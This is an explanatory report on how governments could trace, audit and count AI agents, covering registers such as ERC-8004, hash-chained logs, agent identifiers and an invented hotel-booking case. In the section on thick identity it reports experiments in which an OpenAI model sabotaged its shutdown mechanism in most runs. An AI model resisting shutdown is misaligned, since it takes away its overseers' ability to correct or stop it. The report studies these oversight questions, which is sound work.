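# Legibility to the State: What Governments Need in Order to Query, Audit and Map AI Agents

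## What it means for a government to see an AI agent

An AI agent is an AI system that takes a general instruction, makes a plan, and carries it out with tools such as a browser, email, payments or code. An agent is legible to the state when a public authority can find out who is accountable for it, what it did, and how many agents of its kind operate in the authority's territory. Governments can already do most of this for people, land, companies and cars, because earlier governments spent centuries imposing surnames, surveying fields and opening registers. Governments have yet to do most of the equivalent work for AI agents.

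### Agents and the people around them

An AI agent can send a letter, read the reply and act on it, while a chatbot that drafts a letter leaves the user to send it. In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield (2026) gives other examples of what agents can do, such as signing contracts, putting up websites and running the code that operates a machine. Noam Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, describes the change as one from tools to actors. In his account, a person using a tool picks the task and controls each step, whereas an agent receives a goal and finds the steps itself.

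The boundary between AI agents and other AI systems is not sharp. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* concedes that people use the term inconsistently, though most agree that an agent must take in information from its surroundings and act on it in ways that can affect those surroundings. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell et al., 2024) treats agency as a matter of degree. A system has more of it the less its makers specify its behaviour, the more it pursues goals, the more directly it affects the world, and the longer the period over which it can work. An image classifier has little agency. The paper says the same of a bare language model, which it considers an agent only when someone adds memory, tools and a planning routine. A government must therefore decide how much agency makes a system an agent before it can count agents. Knowing the model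 also does not tell an official which agent made a given booking, since many agents with different tools and instructions can run on the same model.

Many people now use agents. On 8 September 2026, Meta launched Muse, a personal agent that browses the web, sends email and books travel. By 21 October, more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set it up, according to company statements reported in *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* (Osmonbekov, 2026). A quarter of them use it daily. They use it most for shopping, with an average purchase of over $200, and in the first week Meta had to ask the payment company Stripe to raise credit limits. Three weeks after the launch, Meta released a version for small firms, which *The Future Is for Everyone* (Meta, 2026) presents as an agent that works in the background towards the business's goals. Meta is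 also developing a standard with Shopify and Walmart for dealings between customers' and sellers' agents, so software may soon act on both sides of an ordinary purchase.

Large companies are ahead of smaller ones in using agents. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), a McKinsey survey of 1,719 respondents in 97 countries, found that 40 per cent of respondents at organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue reported scaling up their use of agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. At smaller organisations the share stayed at 22 per cent. Benaich (2026) cautions in *AI adoption in 2026* that the survey is not a count of firms. Neither McKinsey's figures nor Meta's count agents, because Meta's cover people and McKinsey's cover organisations, and a person or organisation may run one agent or many.

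Each agent involves several parties. The principal is the person or organisation it acts for. The EU AI Act's *Article 3* defines two more roles. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name or trademark. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional use.

Because of that exception, an agent's principal is not always its deployer under the Act. If a hotel chain subscribes to a pricing agent from a software firm, the chain is both principal and deployer, and the software firm is the provider. But a traveller who asks Muse to book a room for a holiday is only the principal, because the use is private. Chan and colleagues use "deployer" for the company that operates a system and serves it to users, which in the traveller's case would be Meta. An official who asks two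 companies for "the deployer" could therefore get two different kinds of answer.

The most important party to an authority is the responsible entity, meaning the person or organisation that the law can hold to account for what the agent did. At present, this cannot be the agent itself. Kolt explains that the leading American restatement of agency law treats computer programs as instruments of their users, incapable of being principals or agents in the legal sense. The responsible entity may be the principal, the deployer or the provider, depending on a country's liability rules.

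It was often easy to tell who was behind an early agent. Hadfield notes that agents on sale in mid-2025, such as OpenAI's Operator, could not buy anything until the user typed in a name and card number. Developers want agents that work for days without such interruptions, but each interruption they remove is also one less occasion for a person to give a name.

### Legibility before computers

The term "legibility" comes from *Seeing Like a State* (1998) by the political scientist James C. Scott. He describes the premodern state as "partially blind" because it knew very little about its subjects' wealth, their land and harvests, where they lived or even who they were. Villagers knew all this about one another, but in forms that only they could use. Scott uses "legibility" to mean the rearrangement of names, land and measures into standard forms that an official can read from a distance, without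 a local guide.

In *The Trouble with the View from Above* (Cato Unbound, 2010), Scott describes a road between Durham and Guilford, Connecticut. People in Durham call it the Guilford Road, while people in Guilford call it the Durham Road. Several other nearby towns also have a Durham Road. These names work for the people who use them but are useless to an ambulance dispatcher, so the state calls the road Route 77, a number that no other state road has.

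Measures had the same defect on a larger scale. In the eighteenth century, a *pinte* held 0.93 litres in Paris and 3.33 in the town of Précy-sous-Thil. Without common units, French ministers could hardly compare grain prices between regions or tell where a shortage was coming, and food shortages were among the most serious threats to the crown. They had to rely on nobles and clergy to interpret local conditions, and Scott observes that these guides took full advantage of their position.

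To tax land, states needed a cadastral map and a property register. The map, a survey of all landholdings drawn to scale, gives each plot a number, and the register links that number to an owner who must pay the tax. The map does not record the soil, the crop or who gathers mushrooms on a plot, because the tax office first needs a boundary and a person to bill. Where villagers held land in common, or where one household farmed ten or fifteen scattered strips, as in parts of Russia, officials could not draw such a map until they had changed how people owned land.

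To be visible to the state, people needed fixed names. When Florence attempted a census of its subjects and their wealth in 1427, most Tuscans had no family name, and a man would identify himself as Luigi, son of Giovanni, son of Paolo. A third of households in the city gave a second name, but only a tenth did in the countryside, where the state's reach was weakest. The census failed partly because people resisted it, since they had good reason to suspect that a list of names would lead to a tax.

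In 1849 the Spanish governor of the Philippines issued a catalogue of surnames, had local officials assign them, and forbade priests and officials to accept any document that did not use them. He expected the resulting register to cost up to 20,000 pesos and to bring in at least 100,000 a year. But the clerks rarely recorded people's previous names, so officials found it very hard to trace anyone's property or tax payments from before the change. A registry of AI agents could easily have the same fault if it issued new identifiers with no link to the old ones, which would cut officials off from the agents' earlier records.

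These schemes share three elements: a unit or name that means the same thing everywhere, a list that ties it to someone who can be held responsible, and a penalty or inconvenience for those who stay off the list. Modern registers have the same elements. A company that does business in an American state files the name and address of someone authorised to receive legal papers, so a customer with a claim doesn't have to find the shareholders. A car carries a unique vehicle identification number, and its owner must register it with a motor vehicle department, because the number identifies only the car unless a register links it to a person. Hadfield treats both registers as successors to the surnames and land maps that Scott describes, and argues that AI agents should be registered next.

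Scott's account of what an official at a distance needs carries over to AI agents almost intact, though agents change much faster than fields. Even a cadastral map, which Scott likens to a still photograph of a river, is out of date as soon as an heir divides a plot. Chan and colleagues point out that an agent may start other agents to do parts of its task, for instance by calling copies of itself, and that there are no established methods for telling when it has done so. In this respect agents are less like farmland than like the nomads, pedlars and runaway serfs whose troubles with the state first led Scott to the subject. His book also warns about what states destroy when they simplify, and that warning applies to agents too.

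### Query, audit and map

Chan and colleagues use "visibility" to mean information about who uses agents, and where, why and how they use them. An authority needs this information for three tasks, each of which leads to a different official decision.

To query an AI agent is to start from something it did, such as sending a message, making a payment or making a booking, and ask who is behind the agent. Authorities use the answer to decide whom to contact. An authority needs a name and an address before it can demand information, serve legal papers or order anyone to stop, and a court cannot hear a case without a defendant it can reach. A query can succeed without showing whether anyone did wrong.

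Auditing an agent means reconstructing what it did and judging that against a rule. The authority needs a history of the agent's actions in order, with their times, the tools it used and the permissions it relied on. The authority then decides whether somebody broke the law and what should follow, such as a fine, an order to compensate customers or no further action. An audit can also clear people, so a company whose agent did exactly what its customer asked has as much interest in a readable history as the authority does.

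Mapping means describing the whole population of agents in a market or country, including how many there are, what they do and for whom. It helps a government decide whether to open an inquiry into a whole sector, write a new regulation or hire more inspectors. Some harms show up only at this level. Chan and colleagues give the example of agents that screen and hire job applicants, where a bias that is hard to detect in one company may become clear across many. They also cite the "flash crash" of 2010, in which automated trading programs amplified one another's reactions. An authority that audited such programs one at a time could find no fault in any of them and miss the danger created by their interaction.

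The tasks also need different information. A statistical office can map agents without learning any names, just as a census can publish totals while keeping individual returns closed. A query needs only one name. Full state legibility requires that an authorised public body can do all three: trace an act to a responsible entity, read the agent's history in standard fields, and ask questions about all the agents within its remit.

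### An invented case: the hotel complaints

In a hypothetical case, a national consumer authority receives 300 complaints about hotel prices. The complainants say that software agents reserve large numbers of rooms with free cancellation, hold them while the remaining rooms become scarce and expensive, and cancel shortly before payment is due. The rooms then go back on sale at the higher price. The authority has only some booking times and one agent identifier, a code that marks actions as coming from a particular agent.

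The complaints may well describe a real scheme, which a hotel or a reseller could run to make its own rooms look scarce. But the bookings may also have been innocent. Thousands of travellers may have told their personal agents to hold a few refundable rooms while they decided, and the agents may have cancelled the spare ones on the last day they could do so for free. The booking times could look much the same in both cases. The number of complaints doesn't help tell them apart either, since one agent could have caused all 300, or 300 agents could have caused one each.

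The authority has three questions to answer.

1. Who answers for the agent behind the identifier? Until the authority knows, it has nobody to write to. The code may mean a great deal to the company that issued it and nothing to anyone else, much like "the Durham Road".

2. What did the agent do, and on whose instructions? A booking site sees only the reservations that pass through it, while the company that operates the agent can generally see everything the agent did. The authority must establish whether someone told the agent to keep rooms off the market or only to find a good one, because that may decide whether it has a case at all.

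3. How many agents reserve and cancel rooms in this way, and for how many principals? If one company is behind them, the authority can proceed against that company. If the pattern comes from thousands of unconnected travellers, there may be no offender to pursue, and the remedy may lie in new rules on free cancellation.

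## Why a record that anyone can check may still tell a government little

The agent identifier in the hotel case might lead the consumer authority to a record that anyone can read and nobody can secretly alter, but the authority might still not know whom to write to. A record is publicly verifiable when anyone can check, without trusting its keeper, which key signed it and that nobody has changed it since. Legibility to the state depends instead on whether an authority can query, audit and map agents. A publicly verifiable record may not make this possible, and an authority can do it well enough with records that the public never sees.

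### How signatures and hash chains work

Public verifiability usually relies on digital signatures and hash chains. An agent's operator generates a pair of long numbers, a private key that it keeps secret and a public key that it gives out. Signing software combines the private key with the text of a record to produce a signature. Anyone with the text, the signature and the public key can then test whether the three match, and the test fails if even one character of the text has changed. In ed25519, a common signature scheme, a public key is 32 bytes and a signature is 64, so an operator can easily attach a signature to every action.

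A signature protects a single record. It does not reveal whether somebody has removed a record from the middle of a log, and operators use hash chains to close that gap. A hash function turns any text into a number of fixed length, which serves as the text's fingerprint. The same text always gives the same fingerprint, and with a good function nobody can in practice find a second text that gives it too. In a hash chain, the keeper of the log calculates each fingerprint from the new entry and the fingerprint before it:

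hᵢ = H(eᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

Here eᵢ is entry number i, hᵢ₋₁ is the previous fingerprint and H is the hash function. Each fingerprint therefore depends on every entry up to that point.

A toy function is simple enough to calculate by hand. It multiplies the number of rooms in an entry by 7, adds 3 times the previous fingerprint, and keeps the remainder after dividing the sum by 97. The chain starts from an agreed value, h₀ = 1.

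| Entry | Calculation | Fingerprint (remainder) |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The agent reserves 40 rooms | 7 × 40 + 3 × 1 = 283 | h₁ = 89 |
| 2. The agent reserves 25 rooms | 7 × 25 + 3 × 89 = 442 | h₂ = 54 |
| 3. The agent cancels 65 rooms | 7 × 65 + 3 × 54 = 617 | h₃ = 35 |

Suppose the operator later changes the second entry from 25 rooms to 5. Anyone who repeats the calculation gets 11 for h₂ and 3 for h₃, instead of 54 and 35. If the operator deletes the second entry, the chain ends in 43.

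The check works only if someone other than the operator already holds the final fingerprint. An operator with the only copy can change an entry, recalculate the fingerprints from that point on and present a consistent chain. Operators therefore deposit fingerprints with outsiders at regular intervals, or post them on a blockchain, a ledger copied across many independent computers. The toy function has only 97 possible results, so a forger will soon find other entries that give the same final fingerprint, 35. Keccak-256, the function used on the Ethereum blockchain, has 2²⁵⁶ possible results.

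### What a perfect chain leaves out

If a chain passes the check, its entries are the ones the operator logged, in the same order. The authority would also want to know several things that the check cannot establish.

- Whether the log is complete and true. If the agent made another booking through a second account and nobody logged it, h₃ is still 35. An operator who enters 25 rooms when the agent reserved 45 gets a valid fingerprint for a false statement. The authority could discover either only by comparing the log with an outside source, such as the hotels' own booking records.
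- Who holds the key. The mathematics ties a public key to a private key, and neither of them to a person. The holder can copy the private key, sell it or lose it to a thief, and one person can hold thousands.
- Whether the act was lawful. The three entries above would fit a scheme to make rooms look scarce. They would also fit a tour operator whose group dropped out.

An experiment in *Internalising the Identity Primitive* (Suzuki, 2026) tied an agent unusually closely to its private key. Suzuki built a small agent on a test network of the Solana blockchain and derived its neural network mathematically from the key. Over a run of 2.36 days, the agent signed each step and chained it to the one before. In separate tests, the blockchain rejected a step from a substituted network. Outsiders can therefore check that the same network acted throughout, which an ordinary log does not establish. Suzuki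 notes, however, that the proofs do not cover custody of the key or the operator's behaviour, and an operator who keeps the agent on a single machine can still halt or seize it. Tamper-evident logs for commercial agents have the same limits.

### Four conditions for legibility to the state

An authority can fully use an agent's records only when all four of the following conditions hold. The conditions are this report's own analysis, and no statute or technical standard sets them out in this form.

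- Resolution: an official can get from the agent identifier to a named responsible entity that the authority can reach. A wallet address or customer number is enough only if somebody holds the list that turns it into a name, and the name has to belong to someone who can receive a letter.
- Standard fields: records from different companies have the same fields with the same meanings. Without them, officials may manage to read one company's log with the help of its engineers, but they cannot compare ten.
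- Coverage: the register or reporting system includes a large and known share of the agents operating in the jurisdiction. If officials do not know the share, they cannot tell whether a pattern in the records is also a pattern in the market.
- Legal authority: the law lets the public body obtain the record and use it for the purpose at hand. An official can download public data without a warrant, but data protection law may still restrict what the authority does with them.

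A query depends mainly on resolution, an audit on standard fields and a map on coverage, and all three tasks need legal authority. Each of these conditions can be met in part, and none requires that the public be able to check the record, although an authority has its own reasons to want a log that nobody could have edited after the first complaint.

"Legibility" also has another meaning in writing on AI. The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a statement of AI safety research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, has a companion report on agents that lists legibility among its ten principles. There, legibility means that people can understand an agent's decisions, including its plan, its choice of tools and its reasoning steps. This is close to explainability, the effort to show why an AI system produced a particular output.

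State legibility concerns who is behind an agent and what it did, and an authority can know both without knowing the agent's reasons. For example, the authority might have the operator's address and a list of every booking, even though nobody can explain why the model preferred one hotel to another. Conversely, a booking agent might clearly explain to its user why it held six rooms while the authority has no way to trace the agent. State legibility also differs from making government web pages and statutes easy for AI systems to read, which helps agents get information about the state.

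### ERC-8004, a public register without names

In August 2025, De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025) proposed *ERC-8004*, a standard for registering AI agents on Ethereum, a public blockchain that also runs programs. They wanted agents from different organisations to be able to find and assess one another without already trusting each other. The standard went live on 29 January 2026. It understandably serves regulators badly, since it was not designed for them. Still, it shows how much information an authority can lack even when a record is open to everyone.

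The standard has three registries. Registration begins when someone with a blockchain wallet calls a function of the identity registry. The registry issues a token, numbers it in sequence and records which wallet owns it. The token can carry a link to a registration file, usually stored elsewhere, with the agent's name, a description and the web addresses where others can reach it. The owner may leave the link blank and fill it in later, let other wallets manage the entry, or transfer the token to a new owner, and no step from registration onward requires anyone to give a legal name.

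The reputation registry holds ratings. A client submits a number, up to two tags that describe what the number measures and, optionally, a link to a file with evidence. The client can later revoke the rating, but the registry keeps it and marks it as revoked. Anyone can add a response. An earlier version of the Ethereum standard limited scores to between 0 and 100 and required clients to have the agent's signed permission to give one. The current registry accepts almost any number from any wallet except those of the agent's owner and authorised operators.

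The validation registry is for recording checks on an agent's work. The agent's owner names a validator and supplies a link to a job's inputs and outputs, along with their hash. The validator examines the job, for example by running it again, and replies with a score from 0 (fail) to 100 (pass). This registry was mostly unimplemented in the spring of 2026. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, found no working copy on any of the three blockchains they studied.

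The study covers all 173,473 agents registered and all of the roughly 155,000 ratings posted on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base from launch to 13 May 2026. The researchers downloaded the linked files and checked whether each agent had one in the correct format that declared at least one service. They searched the files attached to ratings for proof of a payment or a link to a task. To find coordinated reviewers, they grouped those whose wallets had first received money from the same wallet.

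| Findings of Xiong and colleagues | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with no link to a file | 53% | 9% | 37% |
| Agents with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings with no evidence of a payment or task | 98.7% | 100% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left once flagged ones are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

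On these figures, roughly 12,000 agents, or about 7 per cent of those registered, had a valid file and declared a service. The finding about reviewers is less certain than the rest, since one funder may supply wallets to many unconnected people. But Xiong and colleagues also saw linked groups of reviewers give the same scores and tags to long lists of agents, which looks more like automation than customer reviews.

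An authority that queries the register gets only a wallet address, and even that can mislead. On Base, an account associated with the platform Nookplot received 6,975 agent tokens and passed on 6,909 of them to different addresses, so an official who checked only the first owner of those tokens would have found a distributor.

A government would also learn little from an audit, because most of what the agents do for their users happens outside the blockchain, where the researchers could not observe it. The ratings are no substitute, because they have no standard meaning. On Ethereum, some reviewers who chose the tag "review" scored out of 5 and others apparently out of 100, so a 4 could be a very good score or a very bad one. The ratings are also easy to manipulate, and submitting one on Base typically costs $0.0027. The most-rated agent in the study had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9,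 and a single rating of about minus 155,000 would bring that average to zero.

*From Agent Identity to Agent Economy* (Mafrur and Khusumanegara, 2026) reached similar conclusions about the first 10,000 agents on Ethereum, using data up to 9 April. Only 67 agents declared a service and 628 had a rating. Nineteen had a description, a service, a rating and a registration on another blockchain. All 10,000 agents belonged to 394 wallets, and ten of those wallets owned 51.4 per cent. The data came from *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (2026), which has descriptions for only 72 of the 2,144 agents that linked to a file. Some agents that looked empty may therefore have had a service behind a link that failed to open.

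Mapping is harder still, because nobody knows what share of all agents the registry holds, and researchers disagree on how many entries it has. Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Web4 Agent Economy*, counted 386,665 registrations on 26 blockchains on 3 August 2026, including 29,172 on Ethereum and 40,591 on Base. Their Ethereum and Base figures are lower than those of Xiong and colleagues, though they collected them nearly three months later. This is probably because Xiong and colleagues read each registration from the blockchain, while Jin and colleagues took totals for each network from a public registry service. An official who wanted the number of agents on Base would have to choose between two published totals that differ by a fifth, and neither is a count of active agents.

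Registrations are also easy to multiply. *Web3 x AI Agents* (2025) points out that the cost of creating an entry limits how much it means, and describes two practices that inflate the totals. Some people register many agents from one wallet. Others appear to open many wallets with one agent in each, hoping to collect the free tokens that blockchain projects give to early users. If many registrations came from the second practice, the register would seem to show thousands of small owners when there were far fewer.

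Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, trace the weakness to the kind of identity on offer. ERC-8004 gives an agent a "protocol identity", a lasting number on the blockchain, but does not tie that number to a person or firm that would bear the consequences of misconduct. Their economic model shows when this matters. Let v be the value of the business that clients entrust to an agent, θ the share of it that the agent could steal, f the fee rate for honest work and κ the cost of starting again after misconduct. If one ignores running costs and future income, cheating pays more than honest work when

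(θ − f) × v > κ

Suppose that clients entrust $10,000 to an agent, its operator can steal half of it, and the fee is 2 per cent. Cheating then brings in $4,800 more than honest work, so starting again under a new number would have to cost more than that to deter theft. But a new number on a blockchain is cheap, and the operator can discard the old one to which the public record of the theft is attached. In the full model, a deposit that the operator would forfeit, or the wish to keep a good reputation and its future income, can still restrain the operator.

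### Whether credentials could supply the name

Defenders of open registries reasonably reply that an agent's record could carry proof of the legal person behind it. An issuer, such as a bank or a company registry, would check a person's documents and sign a digital credential linking that person to a public key. The person would use the key to authorise the agent, and anyone dealing with the agent could check the issuer's signature. The person need not reveal their name to everyone, because a zero-knowledge proof can show that some verified person authorised the agent without disclosing anything more. ERC-8004 already allows for this, since a registration file can list a decentralised identifier, to which issuers can attach credentials.

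*The ERC-8004 Accountability Gap* announces a registry along these lines from Concordium, a company whose blockchain has built-in identity checks. The person's identity would stay encrypted, and an authority could obtain it only with a Swiss court order. Concordium has a product to sell, but its main complaint, that ERC-8004 lacks a link to a verified person, is accurate, and Gatta and colleagues make the same point. Concordium's claim that only a blockchain with built-in identity can fill the gap is much less convincing. Banks identify their customers over an internet that has no built-in identity, and a booking site could also turn away agents without a credential.

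A blockchain-based register, such as the legal scholar Kevin Werbach has proposed, could in this way be both publicly verifiable and legible to the state. It would need more than credentials, because a credential mainly helps with resolution, and only partly. Suzuki observes that a decentralised identifier links a person or organisation to a key but does not establish what software acts under that key. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) recommends that an agent's identity bind together its operator, its web endpoint, its model or software version, the powers of its wallet, the tasks it may perform and evidence of its past behaviour. Someone would have to keep all this up to date, because if an owner sold the agent's token and the old credential remained valid, the authority would write to the wrong person.

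Legal authority and coverage would need separate solutions. Under Concordium's plan, a consumer authority in another country would have to go through a Swiss court to get each name. That may be reasonable for a large fraud but is impractical for a disputed hotel booking. While credentials remain voluntary, an operator with something to hide can register elsewhere or not at all. A government that wants coverage has to give operators a reason to join, for instance by requiring businesses to deal only with agents that have credentials.

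### A register that only the government can read

*It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly, 2023) proposed a very different design, which Hadfield has since set out in more detail. Before deploying a frontier model (one of the most advanced AI models), a company would have to register it with the national government. The company would disclose the computing power and quantity of data used in training, the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers), the sources of the data, the tests it had carried out and what it knew about the model's capabilities and risks. The original threshold for registration was just above GPT-4, the largest model available at the time. Developers would face penalties for fraud or incomplete answers, but they would not have to meet any standard or pass any test.

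The government would keep the disclosures confidential. Hadfield compares them to the commercial details that firms give the tax authorities, and treats public transparency as a separate goal that other laws can pursue. Commercial buyers would have to verify that a model had a valid registration, possibly each time their software called it, or face penalties, so foreign developers would have to register to get customers in the country. The government could quickly halt use of a dangerous model by suspending its registration.

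On paper, this proposal for models meets all four conditions. Each entry would name the developer, the law would specify what the developer must report, buyers' checks would enforce coverage, and a statute would let officials obtain and use the information. But outsiders could check very little beyond whether a model was registered. They would not know whether an official had altered an entry after an accident, or whether the agency had received a warning and ignored it. The government could reduce this problem without publishing the entries by depositing their digital fingerprints with an independent body, which could later detect any change.

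The register would not help the consumer authority with its hotels, because thousands of agents may run on one registered model. For agents, Hadfield favours public identification, because a customer or supplier with a claim has to know whom to sue. Confidentiality is much better suited to a register meant to teach officials about a technology than to one that private claimants need to use.

Many agents could be neither publicly verifiable nor legible to the state. A reseller can run an agent on a rented server, keep its log in a private format, and edit or delete entries. Outsiders cannot check the log, and an authority that does not know the reseller exists cannot demand it.

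### What the hotel authority could learn

Suppose the identifier in the hotel complaints is an ERC-8004 number. Within minutes, and without going to court, the authority can find the wallet that owns the agent, the registration date and every rating, and be confident that nobody has tampered with them. Forty wallets have given the agent top marks. But the registration file gives the agent's name as "Travel Helper" and lists a web address that no longer works, so the authority still has no one to contact. It also cannot reconstruct the bookings, because the agent made them on an ordinary travel site and they were not recorded on the blockchain.

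If the identifier is instead an account number at a company that runs agents for its subscribers, the authority can read nothing on its own. With a lawful demand, though, it can obtain the subscriber's name, the instructions and the agent's log, and it can open a case. The company may be under suspicion too, so the authority has to decide how far to trust the log. A hash chain would help if the company had deposited a fingerprint of its log with an outsider every night, because the authority could then check that nobody had rewritten the entries after the complaints began. It would still need the hotels' records to find bookings that the company never logged.

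In both versions the authority has followed one identifier to one wallet or subscriber. It does not yet know whether one firm or thousands of travellers are behind the 300 complaints. To find out, it would need comparable records from every company whose agents book rooms, and some way to estimate how many agents those records miss.

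## Which agent acted, and who answers for it

Even after the consumer authority has traced its identifier to a subscriber, it may not know which agent booked the hotel rooms. One account can cover a single agent or several hundred. Some may have run for only a few minutes, using models from different companies and following instructions the subscriber never saw. The authority has to establish which agents ran, on which models and under whose instructions, before it can say whether one agent or a whole service went wrong, and which of the people and companies involved should answer for it.

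### Why agents are hard to tell apart

Officials can count people by their bodies and cars by their chassis numbers, but nothing about a piece of software marks where one agent ends and the next begins. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) illustrates the problem with a householder in 2030 who lets an AI assistant speed up the home internet connection. The assistant starts seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends cheap open-source agents to examine nearby routers. Three months later two FBI agents arrive, because something in this group has been using a defence contractor's network. By then the open-source agents no longer exist, nobody claims the agent that approved the connection, and the householder cannot say how many agents took part.

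Copying causes much of the difficulty in identifying which agent acted. An operator can copy an agent's model, its model and instructions, or its entire conversation so far. In the last case, both copies have the same history, and neither has a better claim to be the original. Agents also start sub-agents, which handle part of a task and then stop. The developer of Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, says it can direct up to 100 sub-agents. Agents in such a group may run on models from several companies, and an agent may begin a task on one model and finish it on another. Over time, an operator may replace an agent's model, instructions and memories one by one, until nothing remains of the agent the user signed up for.

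Grouping agents by their goals would be natural but is difficult, because nobody can yet read goals reliably from the billions of numbers that make up a model. Investigators have to infer goals from behaviour, and two agents may do the same thing for different reasons.

Confusion about which agent acted helps anyone who wants to avoid blame. Arbel and colleagues point out that starting another instance of a model is millions of times easier than stealing a person's identity or setting up a company. Even users who mean no harm may prefer agents that are hard to trace to them, because they cannot be sure what their agents will do.

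### Thin and thick identity

Arbel and colleagues divide the problem of identifying AI agents into thin and thick identity. Thin identity ties every action of an agent to a human principal, much as banks must tie each account to a customer whose identity they have checked. Thick identity distinguishes the agents themselves by sorting them into lasting units, each with stable and coherent goals. Thin identity is close to what resolution requires, but the authority must also be able to reach the person it has named.

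In the hotel case, the authority would establish thin identity if it could show that the bookings came from an agent working for a particular hotel owner. To establish thick identity, it would need to know whether a dozen sub-agents that made the bookings were separate agents or parts of one, and whether the agent that resumes work tomorrow on a newer model is the same agent.

Some legal scholars think thin identity is enough. Jack Balkin, for example, holds that the key question for law is how to divide rights and duties among human beings. Arbel and colleagues reply that a principal may be dead, abroad or unable to pay, and that even a solvent principal who lives nearby often cannot foresee or supervise what an agent does. They imagine a legal system that could punish Walmart for a murder by one of its employees but could not punish the employee. Walmart might have had no way of knowing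 about the plan, but the employee could have chosen not to commit the murder.

If the law is to punish agents, it has to find the right ones. The paper illustrates this with identical twins, Anna and Betty. Whenever either does something wrong, Anna gets the blame. If Betty does not care about Anna, punishing Anna will not deter Betty. But if the twins have the same aims and do not mind who achieves them, Anna may gladly take the punishment after giving her money to Betty. The law should treat the twins as two agents in the first case and as one in the second.

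Copies of an AI agent could be in either position, and there is little evidence about which. Arbel and colleagues cite experiments by Palisade Research in which o3, an OpenAI model, sabotaged its shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs. Models that resisted shutdown did so more often when told in the prompt that the computer held their only copy. Arbel and colleagues take this as a sign that some models extend their concern for themselves to their copies, but the models may only have been reacting to a more dramatic prompt.

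The argument also barely covers how much human liability can do. A hotel owner who must pay for all the harm an agent causes, however careful the owner was, has a reason to test the agent for longer, choose another supplier or not use an agent at all. This works even if the owner can't foresee each booking. The comparison with Walmart has another weakness, because an employee has wages, a home and liberty to lose, while an agent today has nothing of its own. The law would have to give an agent something to lose before it could punish one.

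### What an identifier can attach to

For either kind of identity, a government has to decide what each identifier should refer to. The table compares five options. "Deployer" here means the company that runs an agent for its users.

| The identifier marks | An authority can find out | It would still not know |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Which company developed it, and which other agents might share a fault | Which of the thousands of agents on that model made a booking, or for whom |
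| A running instance | Which session made the booking, and what else that session did | Whose session it was, unless the identifier links to a user |
| An account or key | Which customer of one service sent the request | Which of the customer's agents sent it, and what they did on other services |
| The deployer | Which company can stop the agent and supply its log | Which of the company's customers gave the task |
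| The principal | Who asked for the work | Which agent did it, and whether it followed its instructions |

An agent that presents no identifier, or passes for a human customer, escapes all five.

Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *IDs for AI Systems*, favour identifying each instance, which they define roughly as one user's session with an AI system, together with its history. They compare the identifier to an aircraft's tail number, which can be used to look up that aircraft's maintenance and incident history. In their basic design, the identifier combines a code for the system with a code for the instance. It comes with information such as past incidents and the identifiers of any instances that created this one or that it created.

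They also explain why existing records are poor substitutes. A system card, a developer's description of an AI system, is the same for everyone who uses the system. A user account distinguishes between customers but not between one customer's agents. An API key, a code that lets software use an online service, normally works with only one service, so blocking the key does not stop the agent from using others. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) report in *AI Identity* that 45.6 per cent of organisations run agents on shared API keys, while 21.9 per cent treat agents as separate identities.

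An instance identifier alone does not identify a person or company. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) therefore describes identity binding, which means checking the identity of a person or company and linking it to an agent or its actions. The name can stay private, as with identity credentials. An intermediary could release it when a claimant or investigator had good grounds, much as internet providers do in criminal investigations.

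*IDs for AI Systems* describes a hypothetical case in which a user's agent starts several sub-agents with different deployers, and each sub-agent makes fraudulent calls through a telephone company. The company stores the sub-agent's identifier with the record of each call. When victims complain, the police obtain the deployers' logs and follow the links from the sub-agents to the original agent and its user. Chan and colleagues suggest that identifiers might only save time here, because the police could instead ask internet providers to trace IP addresses. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* casts more doubt on that alternative, since IP addresses can change and several people can share one.

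Users can also avoid the links quite easily by copying the text of one session into a new one, or by writing a program that combines agents from two deployers so that neither deployer sees the whole. Chan and colleagues leave two further problems to later work: agents that people run for themselves, and chains in which one company adapts another's system and serves it to customers.

An authority would thus want an instance identifier linked to both a deployer and a principal. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) argue in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* that a useful record also includes the agent's tools, the limits on what it may do, how long its permission lasts and the evidence needed to reconstruct its actions. The parts of such a record have very different lifespans, so a permanent code, like the one Estonia gives each person, suits a principal much better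 than an instance that exists for ten minutes.

### A delegation chain in the hotel case

Suppose a hotel owner in a seaside town pays a pricing firm to increase the hotel's revenue. The firm runs one pricing agent for 60 hotels. One night the agent starts twelve sub-agents on a model that the firm rents from an AI company. They reserve 65 refundable rooms in the town through a travel site and stop running within minutes. Other sub-agents cancel the rooms a week later.

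Surapani and colleagues divide such a chain into five layers: the human user, the operator that configures the agent, the main agent, its sub-agents, and the tools or sites they use. Permission to act passes from the owner to the pricing firm, then to the pricing agent and its sub-agents, which use it on the travel site. The authority has to trace the chain back up from the bookings.

Tracing first fails at the travel site. All twelve sub-agents used the pricing firm's only API key, so the site can name the firm to the authority but cannot tell these bookings from those the firm's agents made for the other 59 hotels. The site could have told them apart if each request had carried an instance identifier and the site had stored it with the booking.

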